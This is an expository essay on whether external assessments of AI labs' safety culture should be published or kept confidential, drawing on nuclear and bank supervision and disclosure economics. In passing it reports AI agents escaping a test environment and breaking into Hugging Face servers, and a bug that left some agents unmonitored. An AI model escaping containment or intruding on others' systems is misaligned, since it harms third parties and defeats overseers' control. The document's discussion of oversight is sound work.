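# Publishing or keeping confidential external assessments of AI lab safety culture

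## What is being assessed, and what can "published" or "confidential" mean?

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk, such as whether staff raise concerns and whether managers act on them. An external assessment of safety culture is a structured judgement by people the organisation does not employ, who interview staff, run surveys, read documents and watch people work. Nuclear operators, banks and hospitals have gone through such assessments for years. Frontier AI labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to admit assessors to their offices only in 2026. Those assessors have so far examined technical systems more than habits and priorities.

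Anyone who assesses a lab's culture has to decide who will read the result. Confidentiality may make staff and managers more willing to describe problems, but publication lets outsiders check the lab and press it to change. Among industries that faced this choice earlier, US nuclear power keeps its plant ratings confidential, while England's healthcare regulator publishes grades for hospitals.

### Safety culture and its visible signs

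Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. Within a few years, people across the nuclear industry were using it without agreeing on what it meant or how to judge it. The same advisory group then wrote the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) to settle what it meant. *Safety Culture* defines the term as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its people that ensure safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention "warranted by their significance".

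Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so the advisers looked for the tangible signs that attitudes leave behind. They were wary of asking managers for a general description, because they expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this. Their appendix therefore relies on questions about particular events. When a safety problem delays a plant's startup, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? Can junior staff take a concern straight to the plant manager, and do they know that they can? Are people rewarded for passing concerns upwards? Can anyone name a case in which attitude to safety decided a promotion?

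The advisers meant these questions for self-examination and warned against turning them into a yes-or-no checklist. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, also warns against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. It describes culture as a frame of permission that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) conclude from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. An assessor who only confirms that the procedures exist therefore learns little.

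### What an assessor would look for at a lab

The question about the delayed startup can also be asked of an AI company. Two days before a model's release, a researcher might find that the software monitoring the company's own AI agents misses some of what they do. An assessor would want to know whom the researcher told, whether the researcher could stop the release or only ask for a delay, and what happened to the release date. The IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document that the agency does not treat as an official publication, lists ten traits of a healthy culture. One that applies directly here is that people establish that an action is safe before they proceed, instead of proceeding until somebody proves it unsafe. The assessor would need to examine several such decisions, including ones where the launch went ahead, because one postponed launch would reveal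 little about the culture.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the company's monitoring of its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The bug is a technical finding, while the speed of the repair is evidence about culture, though weak, because a company may well move faster when an outside assessor is present. How long similar bugs stay open when an ordinary employee reports them would be better evidence.

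Outsiders have a harder time establishing what happens to a person who objects, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and it brought in METR to investigate. Around the start of October it dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the incident and that one, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers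 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three wrote in an open letter that the way the company handled and explained the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak".

The public record does not show which of these accounts is correct. An assessor with access could read the file on the dismissals and compare it with how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules. The assessor could also privately ask the remaining safety staff whether they would raise a concern now. Their answers would matter even if OpenAI's reasons were entirely good, because employees act on what they believe happened.

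European regulators are interested in the same signs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives examples of a healthy risk culture. ASIS International, a security trade body, summarised them in July 2025 as leaders who set the tone, staff with enough independence to assess risks without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers respond to.

### The evidence

Culture assessors mostly work from interviews, staff surveys, documents and observation of meetings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how IAEA visitors to nuclear sites both review documents and procedures and try to learn how employees see safety and risk, how they communicate, and where the organisation puts its resources.

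Documents are the easiest evidence to get and probably the easiest to read too much into. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI developers on their published safety policies. It gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture because its policy mentioned building risk-aware practices into daily work. The nuclear advisers expected everyone to give that answer. Internal records are more useful, because incident logs show whether anybody followed up an alert and how quickly, and board minutes show what directors asked before they approved a release.

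Interviews let an assessor learn what nobody wrote down and compare the official account with the experience of the people it describes. An engineer will speak differently with a manager or a company lawyer in the room. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Charnock and colleagues, who write mainly about technical reviews, list among the difficulties of such access that staff may reveal "concerns they have not raised with management", but hearing those concerns is close to the purpose of a culture assessment.

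A staff survey covers many people in little depth. It can show that a third of a department would hesitate to report a problem, and whether that share has grown since last year, but seldom why. It also matters who answers. In the spring of 2026, METR sent detailed questionnaires about AI use and monitoring to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave an official response. Such responses are useful, but they give management's account, which an anonymous survey of employees can check.

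Observation catches behaviour that people would not think to report. Supervisors at the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), study how the boards of financial institutions make decisions. DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* lists, as one of their questions, whether everyone in the group can make themselves heard. At a lab, assessors could similarly sit in on the meeting that approves a release and compare it with the written process. However, people who know that an outsider is listening may hold back or move the real discussion to a private channel. Each kind of evidence has a similar weakness, so assessors check one kind against another.

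### Who sees what

The terms "published" and "confidential" poorly describe the many arrangements between keeping a report private and posting it online. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. They point out that the bare statement can mislead, because readers may take a lab's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate.

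The public is only one possible audience for an assessment. A board can overrule the managers whom an assessment criticises, an insurer can raise the price of cover, and a regulator can often compel a change. Peer companies can learn from each other's mistakes or be embarrassed by how they compare. Members of CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, compare their safety culture results on an anonymised dashboard. Employees also have a claim to see the results, since they supplied the evidence. The *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance* of the National Energy Board, Canada's former pipeline regulator, presents assessments as a way to inform both an organisation's leaders and its employees.

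What these readers receive also varies. Raw testimony is what a particular person told the assessor. A finding is a specific conclusion with its reasons, for instance that engineers in one division do not report near misses because their managers treat reports as complaints. A rating reduces the assessment to a grade or number. Aggregate lessons draw on many organisations and name none of them. The company's response sets out what it will fix and by when, which outsiders need to know to notice later if nothing has changed.

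The table shows both scales and where the four models that recur most often in debates about disclosure fall on them. These models include the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own assessor, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England.

| | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The full scale | Assessor, management, board, peer companies, insurer, regulator, all staff, public | Raw testimony, detailed findings, a rating, aggregate lessons, the company's response |
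| INPO | Plant management, heads of peer companies, insurer | Detailed findings for the plant, ratings for peers and insurer |
| Dutch central bank | The regulator itself, the institution's management and board | Detailed findings; the public gets aggregate lessons only |
| CQC ratings | Everyone, including the public | A rating, with an inspection report |
| NHS Staff Survey | Everyone, including the public | Survey scores for each organisation; individual answers stay confidential |

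None of the four publishes raw testimony. They differ over findings and ratings, which are the subject of most of the argument about publication.

One assessment can also produce different reports for different audiences, which is called layered disclosure. For its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and one public report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for audits of AI companies, with full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else.

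A company may review a report before it is published. OpenAI, for example, supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". A confidential report may still come out, because a court can order a company to hand over incident reports or board minutes. Charnock and colleagues note that sharing such documents with an assessor can expose them to court-ordered disclosure.

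### The trade-off

People tell an assessor more when they trust that what they say will not harm them or their employer, so sharing an assessment more widely may make them less candid. Sharing it less widely reduces accountability, because outsiders can hold a company to account only for problems they know about.

The drawbacks generally increase along the table, but not evenly. An engineer who thinks a superior suppressed a warning has most to fear from that superior, who would probably see even a narrowly shared report. A report that goes only to management but quotes the engineer could therefore do the engineer more harm than a public report that does not. Anonymity helps here and is compatible with publication. It helps senior managers much less, because they often worry about how the findings will affect the company's reputation or its position in court, and a published assessment has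 to name the company to be useful. Where assessment is voluntary, as it still largely is at AI labs, a lab that dislikes the terms of publication can also refuse to admit the assessor, which leaves neither candour nor accountability.

These questions now matter in practice because labs are negotiating the terms of outsiders' access. After METR's visit to Anthropic, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 to study the Hugging Face incident. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors, who work inside the company with access meant to resemble an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the access fell well short of what the company had promised. The subject matter is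 still technical. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, one of the assessors, describes six weeks of work on the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models.

Safety culture is a natural next subject for external assessment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself, and Brundage and colleagues list safety culture among the things auditors should examine in depth from time to time. If assessors do take it up, they will probably start from the publication terms that they and labs are now writing for technical reviews. Those terms may fit badly, because publishing what an employee said could harm that person's career, a risk that doesn't arise with a log of what an AI agent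 did. The AI Evaluator Forum would let a company remove material from a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. The privacy ground would protect an employee who spoke frankly, but on a team of six, removing the name may not be enough to conceal who spoke.

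## How does publication change what staff say and what companies fix?

An external assessment can get a problem fixed only if somebody tells the assessor about it and the company then acts. Publication probably makes people less likely to report problems and companies more likely to fix the ones that are reported, so whether it gets more problems fixed depends on which effect is larger.

### A simple model

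Let *t* be the chance that someone tells the assessor about a given problem, and *a* the chance that the company fixes it once the assessor has raised it. The assessment then leads the company to fix a share *t* × *a* of its problems. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Assessor is told (*t*) | Company acts (*a*) | Share fixed | Unfixed, but known to the public |
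|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Published | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Published, with more fear | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Publication does slightly better than confidentiality in the second row. In the third row, people are slightly more afraid, the assessor hears about 40% of problems instead of 50%, and publication does worse. The two options break even when *t* × 0.7 = 0.32, at a *t* of about 0.46.

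Publication gets more problems fixed than confidentiality does if it raises the chance that the company acts by a larger factor than it lowers the chance that staff report a problem. Here the chance of action rises by a factor of 1.75, so publication stays ahead as long as the assessor still hears at least 57% of what staff would have said in confidence. This threshold depends on how often the company acts on private criticism. If it already fixed 60% of the problems that an assessor raised confidentially, confidentiality would get 48% of all problems fixed, and staff would have to report about 69% of all problems for publication to match that. Publication therefore helps most at companies that ignore private criticism.

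The model leaves out a good deal, above all the value of the information to people outside the company. In the third row, 12% of the company's problems become public but remain unfixed. A regulator, customer or job applicant can use that information even if the company does nothing. If making an unfixed problem public is worth a fraction *w* of a repair, the third row scores 0.28 + 0.12*w*, which is more than 0.32 when *w* exceeds one third. Someone who cares a lot about accountability could reasonably prefer publication even where it gets fewer problems fixed.

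The model also treats all problems as equally serious, although people will probably hold back the most damaging ones first. It treats *t* and *a* as independent, but they may not be. Some employees keep quiet because they expect nothing to change, and they might say more if publication makes a repair more likely. A company that fears a public report may also fix things before the assessor arrives, and the model doesn't count those fixes. Finally, the model assumes that the company agrees to be assessed. The second row's small advantage disappears if about 9% of companies refuse an assessment because the result will be public.

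### Why companies might publish by choice

Where assessment is voluntary, one compromise is to let each company decide whether to release its own result. Two economics papers from 1981 suggest that nearly all companies may then publish.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would lose money by announcing "at least six", since buyers would pay more on hearing "at least seven". Buyers therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean an empty box. The seller foresees this and gives the true number. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist, who has no competition pushing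 it to disclose.

The same reasoning works for safety culture scores. Suppose an assessor privately gives each of five labs a different whole-number score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Outsiders know this, but not which lab got which score. If all five labs stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 3, for each. The labs with a 5 and a 4 look better if they publish, so they do. Outsiders can now work out that the silent labs have a 1, a 2 and a 3, and they assume 2 for each. That gives the lab with a 3 a reason to publish. The last two average 1.5, so the lab with a 2 publishes as well. The lab with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, but outsiders can now infer its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling.

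Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who is allowed to withhold data about a product but not to falsify it. The buyer assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than to disclose everything.

The argument depends on several conditions that safety culture may not meet. If it applied to AI labs, nobody would need to force them to publish. An assessor would only have to give each lab a score and let the lab decide whether to release it.

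One is that outsiders can check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can easily verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A lab's own statement that it has a strong safety culture is like the doctor's boast. A score that the assessor is willing to confirm is more like the diamond's weight, because outsiders can at least verify what the assessor concluded.

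The audience also has to care about what is disclosed. Milgrom notes that the salesman's game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores the salesman's reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom dismisses it as unnatural because the buyer would be ignoring information about a product they are about to pay for. It is more plausible for safety culture, because someone who buys an AI coding tool may get good code from a lab that handles risk badly, and other people may bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. That customer has little reason to punish a lab for staying silent, though regulators, insurers and prospective employees have more.

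### When silence stays safe

Unravelling also fails if outsiders do not know that a score exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the business. Later economists took from this work the explanation that some managers have nothing to report and cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them.

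Smith sets out the calculation in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and the five scores can illustrate it. Suppose an assessor has graded five of ten labs, again with one lab at each score, and has never visited the others. Outsiders expect an average culture, 3, at an unvisited lab, but they cannot tell which labs the assessor visited. If the labs with a 1 and a 2 keep quiet, seven labs are silent. Their expected scores add up to 5 × 3 + 1 + 2 = 18, an average of about 2.6. That is better than a 2, so the lab with a 2 has no reason to publish, and the unravelling stops there. The labs with a 3, 4 or 5 publish. Outsiders then rate each silent lab at about 2.6, which is too high for the two weakest labs and slightly too low, on average, for the five unassessed ones.

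Labs with low scores have less to gain from silence as assessment becomes more common. If assessors have graded nine labs in ten, with the scores still evenly spread, the score outsiders would infer from silence falls to about 1.7, so every lab with a 2 publishes and only those with a 1 still gain by keeping quiet. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, Jiang (2025) says investors give silent companies the benefit of the doubt, but withdraw it when they think a company probably has information. Jiang adds that bad news from other sources makes a company more likely to release its own.

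This gives some value to merely announcing that an assessment took place. Some readers may mistake the announcement for approval, as Charnock and colleagues warn, but a sceptical reader could hold it against the lab, which can no longer pretend that there was nothing to report. By naming the four companies in its first Frontier Risk Report, METR revealed that a private report existed for each of them. But those reports contain no common score that the companies could release and readers could compare, which leaves little basis for unravelling.

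Much therefore depends on how sceptical readers are. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and the players who withheld bad news predicted receivers' responses accurately on average. Readers of safety culture reports get very little such feedback, because they may not learn for years, if ever, that a lab's silence was a warning.

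Publication also has drawbacks, such as legal review or the release of details that competitors can use. In the earlier example of five labs that everyone knows have scores, if these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 0.75 points, the labs with a 5, a 4 and a 3 still publish in turn. The lab with a 2 stays silent because publishing would leave it with 1.25, less than the 1.5 that outsiders assume for the last two silent labs.

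Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that companies may all still disclose despite moderate costs if very bad outcomes are common enough, because outsiders then take silence as a sign of a very bad result. They also found that many of managers' earnings forecasts contained bad news, which classic models with one fixed disclosure cost would rule out. They explain this by suggesting that the cost differs between companies and that outsiders cannot see it, so a company with a poor result might publish because its own cost is low.

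A company that publishes an assessment may still choose which findings to include. In Milgrom's model, a salesman whose buyer can take in only a few pieces of data reports the most favourable ones. If a lab picks five findings out of forty for a public summary, a careful reader should assume that each of the other 35 is no better than the worst of the five, but can't tell how much worse they are. Milgrom's main result also assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. Readers of a culture assessment therefore need the assessor to confirm not only that each published finding is accurate, but also whether the lab left out worse ones.

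### What a supervisor loses by publishing

Unravelling concerns a result that already exists, but publication may also affect whether the assessor can reach an accurate one. Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, made this argument about US bank supervisors in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008).

US supervisors examine most banks at least once a year and grade them on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. The overall grade, known as the CAMELS rating, runs from 1 (best) to 5. Supervisors treat the report and rating as confidential, and a bank may not release them without permission.

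Bank examiners cannot see everything, so they depend partly on what the bank tells them. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain how publication can make a bank less forthcoming. A bank that admits a weakness always has to deal with the supervisor's response, and if the supervisor publishes, it also has to face investors and creditors. This matters little to a healthy bank, but a weak one may decide to say less. The supervisor then has to work with worse information, or spend more to get it, just when that information matters most.

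The table's averages can hide differences between companies. Suppose that half of all problems are at healthy companies and half at weak ones, and that publication leaves *t* at 0.8 in the healthy companies but cuts it to 0.2 in the weak ones. The average *t* is still 0.5, and the overall share of problems fixed is still 35%, compared with 32% at both kinds of company under confidentiality. But the healthy companies now fix 56% of their problems and the weak ones only 14%, so publication raises the overall share while lowering it at the companies where leaving problems unfixed is most dangerous.

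Prescott also concludes that supervisors must stop banks from publishing their own ratings. Otherwise, the strong banks would publish first and the rest would follow, as in the example of the five labs. A supervisor's promise of confidentiality would then protect banks very little, and every bank would know this when it talked to its examiner. The same would apply if an assessor gave every AI lab a comparable score and let each decide whether to release it.

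Prescott and Slivinski make an exception for the stress tests of 2009, in which supervisors checked whether the 19 largest US banks could survive a severe downturn and published the results. Those tests were meant to restore confidence, which secret results could not do. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks*, the Federal Reserve disclosed less detail when it ran stress tests again two years later.

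Prescott's theoretical argument concerns what a bank, as an institution, tells a supervisor with legal powers. An assessor of safety culture also interviews individual employees, whose interests differ from the company's. An engineer who has tried for months to get a problem fixed may welcome publicity that the chief executive fears. The argument therefore applies most directly to managers and the documents they control. It may apply to managers more strongly at AI labs than at banks, because a lab, unlike a bank, can usually refuse to let an examiner in.

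### What secrecy does for the supervisor

Financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt argue for publishing bank examination ratings and raising the penalties for misleading supervisors in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They object that Prescott counts the costs of disclosure but leaves out its benefits, such as investor pressure on a badly run bank. They also point out that banks have reason to mislead supervisors even when ratings are secret, which is why penalties already exist.

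That may work for loans and deposits, where an examiner can check what the bank said against its records, but it would work less well for culture. If a manager doesn't mention that the team is afraid to raise concerns, it would be hard to prove that the manager lied, and an assessor invited by the lab cannot fine anybody.

Their other argument, that outsiders can't tell whether a supervisor is any good when its ratings are secret, applies better to AI labs. Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that examiners often put off a downgrade for several quarters, even when a bank is plainly in trouble, because they fear being wrong. The bank's managers, and sometimes the examiners' own superiors, may challenge a downgrade that lacks overwhelming evidence. With large banks, supervisors may repeatedly warn of a downgrade instead of imposing it. The public doesn't see these delays, challenges or warnings.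 A commentary in Open Banker complains that bank supervisors almost never have to show their work.

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, is their main example. Its supervisors had struggled with the bank for more than 18 months, but the public learned of its condition only when it failed. Their earlier post, *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), suggests that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known more about the bank's positions and uninsured deposits. But they concede that publishing the supervisors' own assessments would probably not have saved the bank, because the assessments were inadequate. The example is therefore better evidence for publishing the underlying facts than for publishing ratings. It also shows that confidentiality does not guarantee a good assessment, since these supervisors had the protection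 Prescott recommends and still acted too late.

Confidentiality can hide a large number of findings. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) reports that 18 large US banks had 221 supervisory findings outstanding in June 2023, up from 157 a year earlier, and that about half of the banks lacked a satisfactory rating. The number may have risen because banks were slow to fix problems or because examiners had started to look harder. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the findings and their dates.

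Supporters of secrecy often warn that publishing a bank's bad rating could set off a run, but Mehran and Spatt call this probably a myth. They cite a 2024 leak that 11 of 22 large banks had a mediocre grade for operational risk. No run followed, but a count across 22 banks reveals much less than a grade for each one, so the leak doesn't settle whether publishing individual ratings would cause runs.

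Publication could also make an assessor more timid. A bank examiner who hesitates to give a bad grade in private, for fear that the bank will challenge it, may hesitate longer if the grade will move the share price. Prescott and Slivinski accept that disclosure might force supervisors to act earlier, but they note that supervisors have their own interests in what they disclose. They suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails, which would keep routine ratings confidential and still give the supervisor a reason to be careful. At an AI lab, though, the failure that triggers the audit might be the disaster that the assessment was meant to prevent.

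### Gaming

Once a result has consequences, companies have a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. Suppose a staff survey finds that 30% of a lab's engineers would hesitate to report a safety problem, and the lab will have to publish next year's figure. Managers could deal with reports faster and stop penalising people who make them. They could also remind everyone before the next survey that a bad figure will hurt the company and therefore the value of employees' shares. Either approach might bring the figure down to 20%, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell which one managers used. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

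Zhao (2023) models a version of this in banking. The bank wants to keep an asset whatever its quality, while the regulator wants it to keep only good ones. The bank can distort its report, at some cost, to make a bad asset look more like a good one. The regulator then learns less from the reports, even accurate ones.

Gaming reduces *a* in the model, because some of the repairs that publication produces are only cosmetic. If a fifth of the repairs in the second row of the table are cosmetic, the real share fixed falls from 0.35 to 0.28, the same as in the row where people are more afraid. The published record would still show 0.35. Gaming also weakens the unravelling argument, because readers learn little about culture from the scores once labs have learned how to score well, even if every lab publishes its score and the assessor vouches for each one.

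A confidential rating that determines a manager's bonus or an insurance premium gives people much the same reason to manipulate it as publication would. The risk of gaming depends on the stakes and on how easily someone can change the result without changing anything else. A single number from a questionnaire that staff know in advance is easy to manipulate. A detailed finding, such as that one division has stopped reporting near misses, is harder to improve for show if the assessor returns and compares what people say with the incident log, though managers who know the assessor will read the log may be careful about what goes into it.

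## Why does the US nuclear industry keep its plant ratings secret?

INPO has privately graded US nuclear plants since the 1980s, and its assessments cover safety culture. Its officials defend the secrecy by arguing, much as Prescott does about banks, that people say more to an assessor who will not publish. INPO gives its report to the plant's owner, but it also shows the results to others who can put pressure on the owner, namely the heads of other nuclear companies and an insurer that the companies own together. In terms of the earlier model, INPO tries to keep *t* high by withholding results from the public, and to raise *a* through pressure from these other parties.

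### How INPO began

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was at low power and there was no serious damage. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the incident, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

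A presidential commission investigated the accident and concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough. It wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The utilities founded INPO the year the commission reported, and every company licensed to run a commercial US reactor has belonged to it ever since. Chief executives of the member companies sit on its board, so the companies INPO grades also govern it.

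The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO's first decade or so in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The companies were hostages because another meltdown anywhere in the country could turn the public against every plant. Each company therefore had a stake in how the worst plant was run, which is why they put up with INPO.

### From the visit to the insurance premium

INPO described its current procedure in January 2025, in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published the report in May 2026, though the chapter still carries a notice against public distribution without INPO's consent.

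A team of about 18 to 25 people visits each plant roughly every four years, and a smaller team visits at the halfway point. The teams include peers who do similar jobs at other companies' plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager from another plant can probably tell a real obstacle from an excuse, and takes ideas back to their own plant. Peers might also be lenient, because the people they evaluate may later evaluate them.

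Before a visit, INPO's staff study the plant's data and observe the plant at a busy time, such as a refuelling shutdown. During the visit, the team watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. It examines operations, maintenance, training and fire protection, and considers safety culture throughout. It judges the plant against standards that INPO and the industry wrote together, which often go beyond what the law requires.

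The team then writes up the plant's strengths and the areas it should improve. The company has to respond to every criticism. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the final report includes the company's commitments to specific repairs. Later teams check whether the repairs worked.

The plant also gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). The grade grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO had prepared indicators on each plant, including an overall judgement of its performance. The executives wanted to know more precisely where they stood, and INPO's board agreed that each should hear such a judgement after every evaluation. The judgement later became a number. By 2007 no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. INPO associated a 3 or 4 with weak self-criticism, widespread equipment problems and leaders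 who set low standards. Culture therefore affects the grade, but so do pumps and training records, and a reader who saw only the number could not tell how much each contributed.

INPO delivers the result at an exit meeting with the company's chief executive, who can overrule the plant manager and find money for repairs. The meeting always covers safety culture. The team also shares impressions it cannot fully document, hoping the company will act before problems become measurable. An evaluator who suspects that shift supervisors are afraid of the plant manager can say so at the meeting. Lawyers reviewing a public report would probably remove that remark, which may be the best practical argument for keeping the meeting private.

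The other chief executives also see the ratings. Rees describes an annual gathering at which INPO's president showed them the latest grades with each company's name attached. An executive with a poor grade was therefore exposed in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to him. INPO itself describes this more vaguely, as "peer-to-peer accountability". The detailed findings about a plant stay with its owner, and members may not pass INPO's reports to anyone outside their own organisation. That ban also prevents the unravelling described earlier.

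The plants' insurer sees more of INPO's findings than their peers do. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement power when one stops. Its members have instructed INPO to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable. INPO's results also affect members' premiums, although INPO doesn't say by how much. In 1991, GAO found that the plants' liability insurers did not receive the reports.

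If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Suspension would limit the company's ability to buy insurance, and a US reactor cannot keep its licence without property insurance.

### INPO's case for secrecy

INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make companies and their staff less open, both at the plant under review and at others that saw what happened. They also expected publication to lower standards. INPO's reports list the ways in which a plant falls short of excellence, even if it is well within the law, and a company that had to defend such a list in public might start doing only what the law requires. The officials added that publication would make INPO look like a second regulator, when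 its job was to help.

The NRC's public grades are at least consistent with the worry about standards. The NRC places every reactor in one of five categories, and Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top one. A grade that 95% of reactors share does little to distinguish an excellent plant from an adequate one. Perhaps nearly all are excellent, or perhaps the categories mainly identify plants that fall below an acceptable level. INPO's grades might show which explanation is right, but outsiders cannot see how those grades are distributed.

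There is less evidence for the claim about openness. In a comment on the newsletter of Jack Devanney, a critic of US nuclear regulation, a reader recalled that plant staff would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they felt justified. This is only one online comment, and staff who want to please an evaluator might hide problems rather than be frank about them.

### What the regulator may read but not keep

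The NRC licenses and inspects plants and can close them, but INPO does not have to send it any findings, as the agency said in a 1990 reply to a request for INPO's evaluations. The NRC (2020) later added that reply to its online library. NRC inspectors do read the evaluations at the plants where they are stationed.

Until 1990, NRC inspectors could largely decide for themselves whether to read INPO's evaluations. In April of that year, a House subcommittee complained that the NRC had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports about the plant's safety. In August, the NRC began requiring inspectors to read each evaluation, record that they had done so, and check whether it broadly matched the agency's own results. Inspectors could not take the evaluation away, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

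The rule against keeping copies is meant to prevent people from obtaining INPO reports through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. If inspectors return the reports after reading them, the NRC has no copy of them to release. NRC staff told GAO that they would release INPO reports in their possession if the law required it. The NRC's library includes INPO evaluations of Browns Ferry, Oconee, Surry and several other plants from the early 1980s, which the agency listed in its response to a request under the Act (NRC 2020).

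INPO's promise of confidentiality has a limit. If its staff discover a breach of federal rules that the company should have reported, they tell the company first. If the company does not report it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

Two members of Congress had asked GAO whether the NRC was relying on this private system instead of doing its own work. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of inspections. But it also found that in 1982 the NRC had cut back on inspections in which an experienced team reviewed how a plant's management controlled its work. The NRC went from ten of these in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing something similar. Staff involved at the time thought INPO's version was more thorough, but only the NRC's findings could support enforcement.

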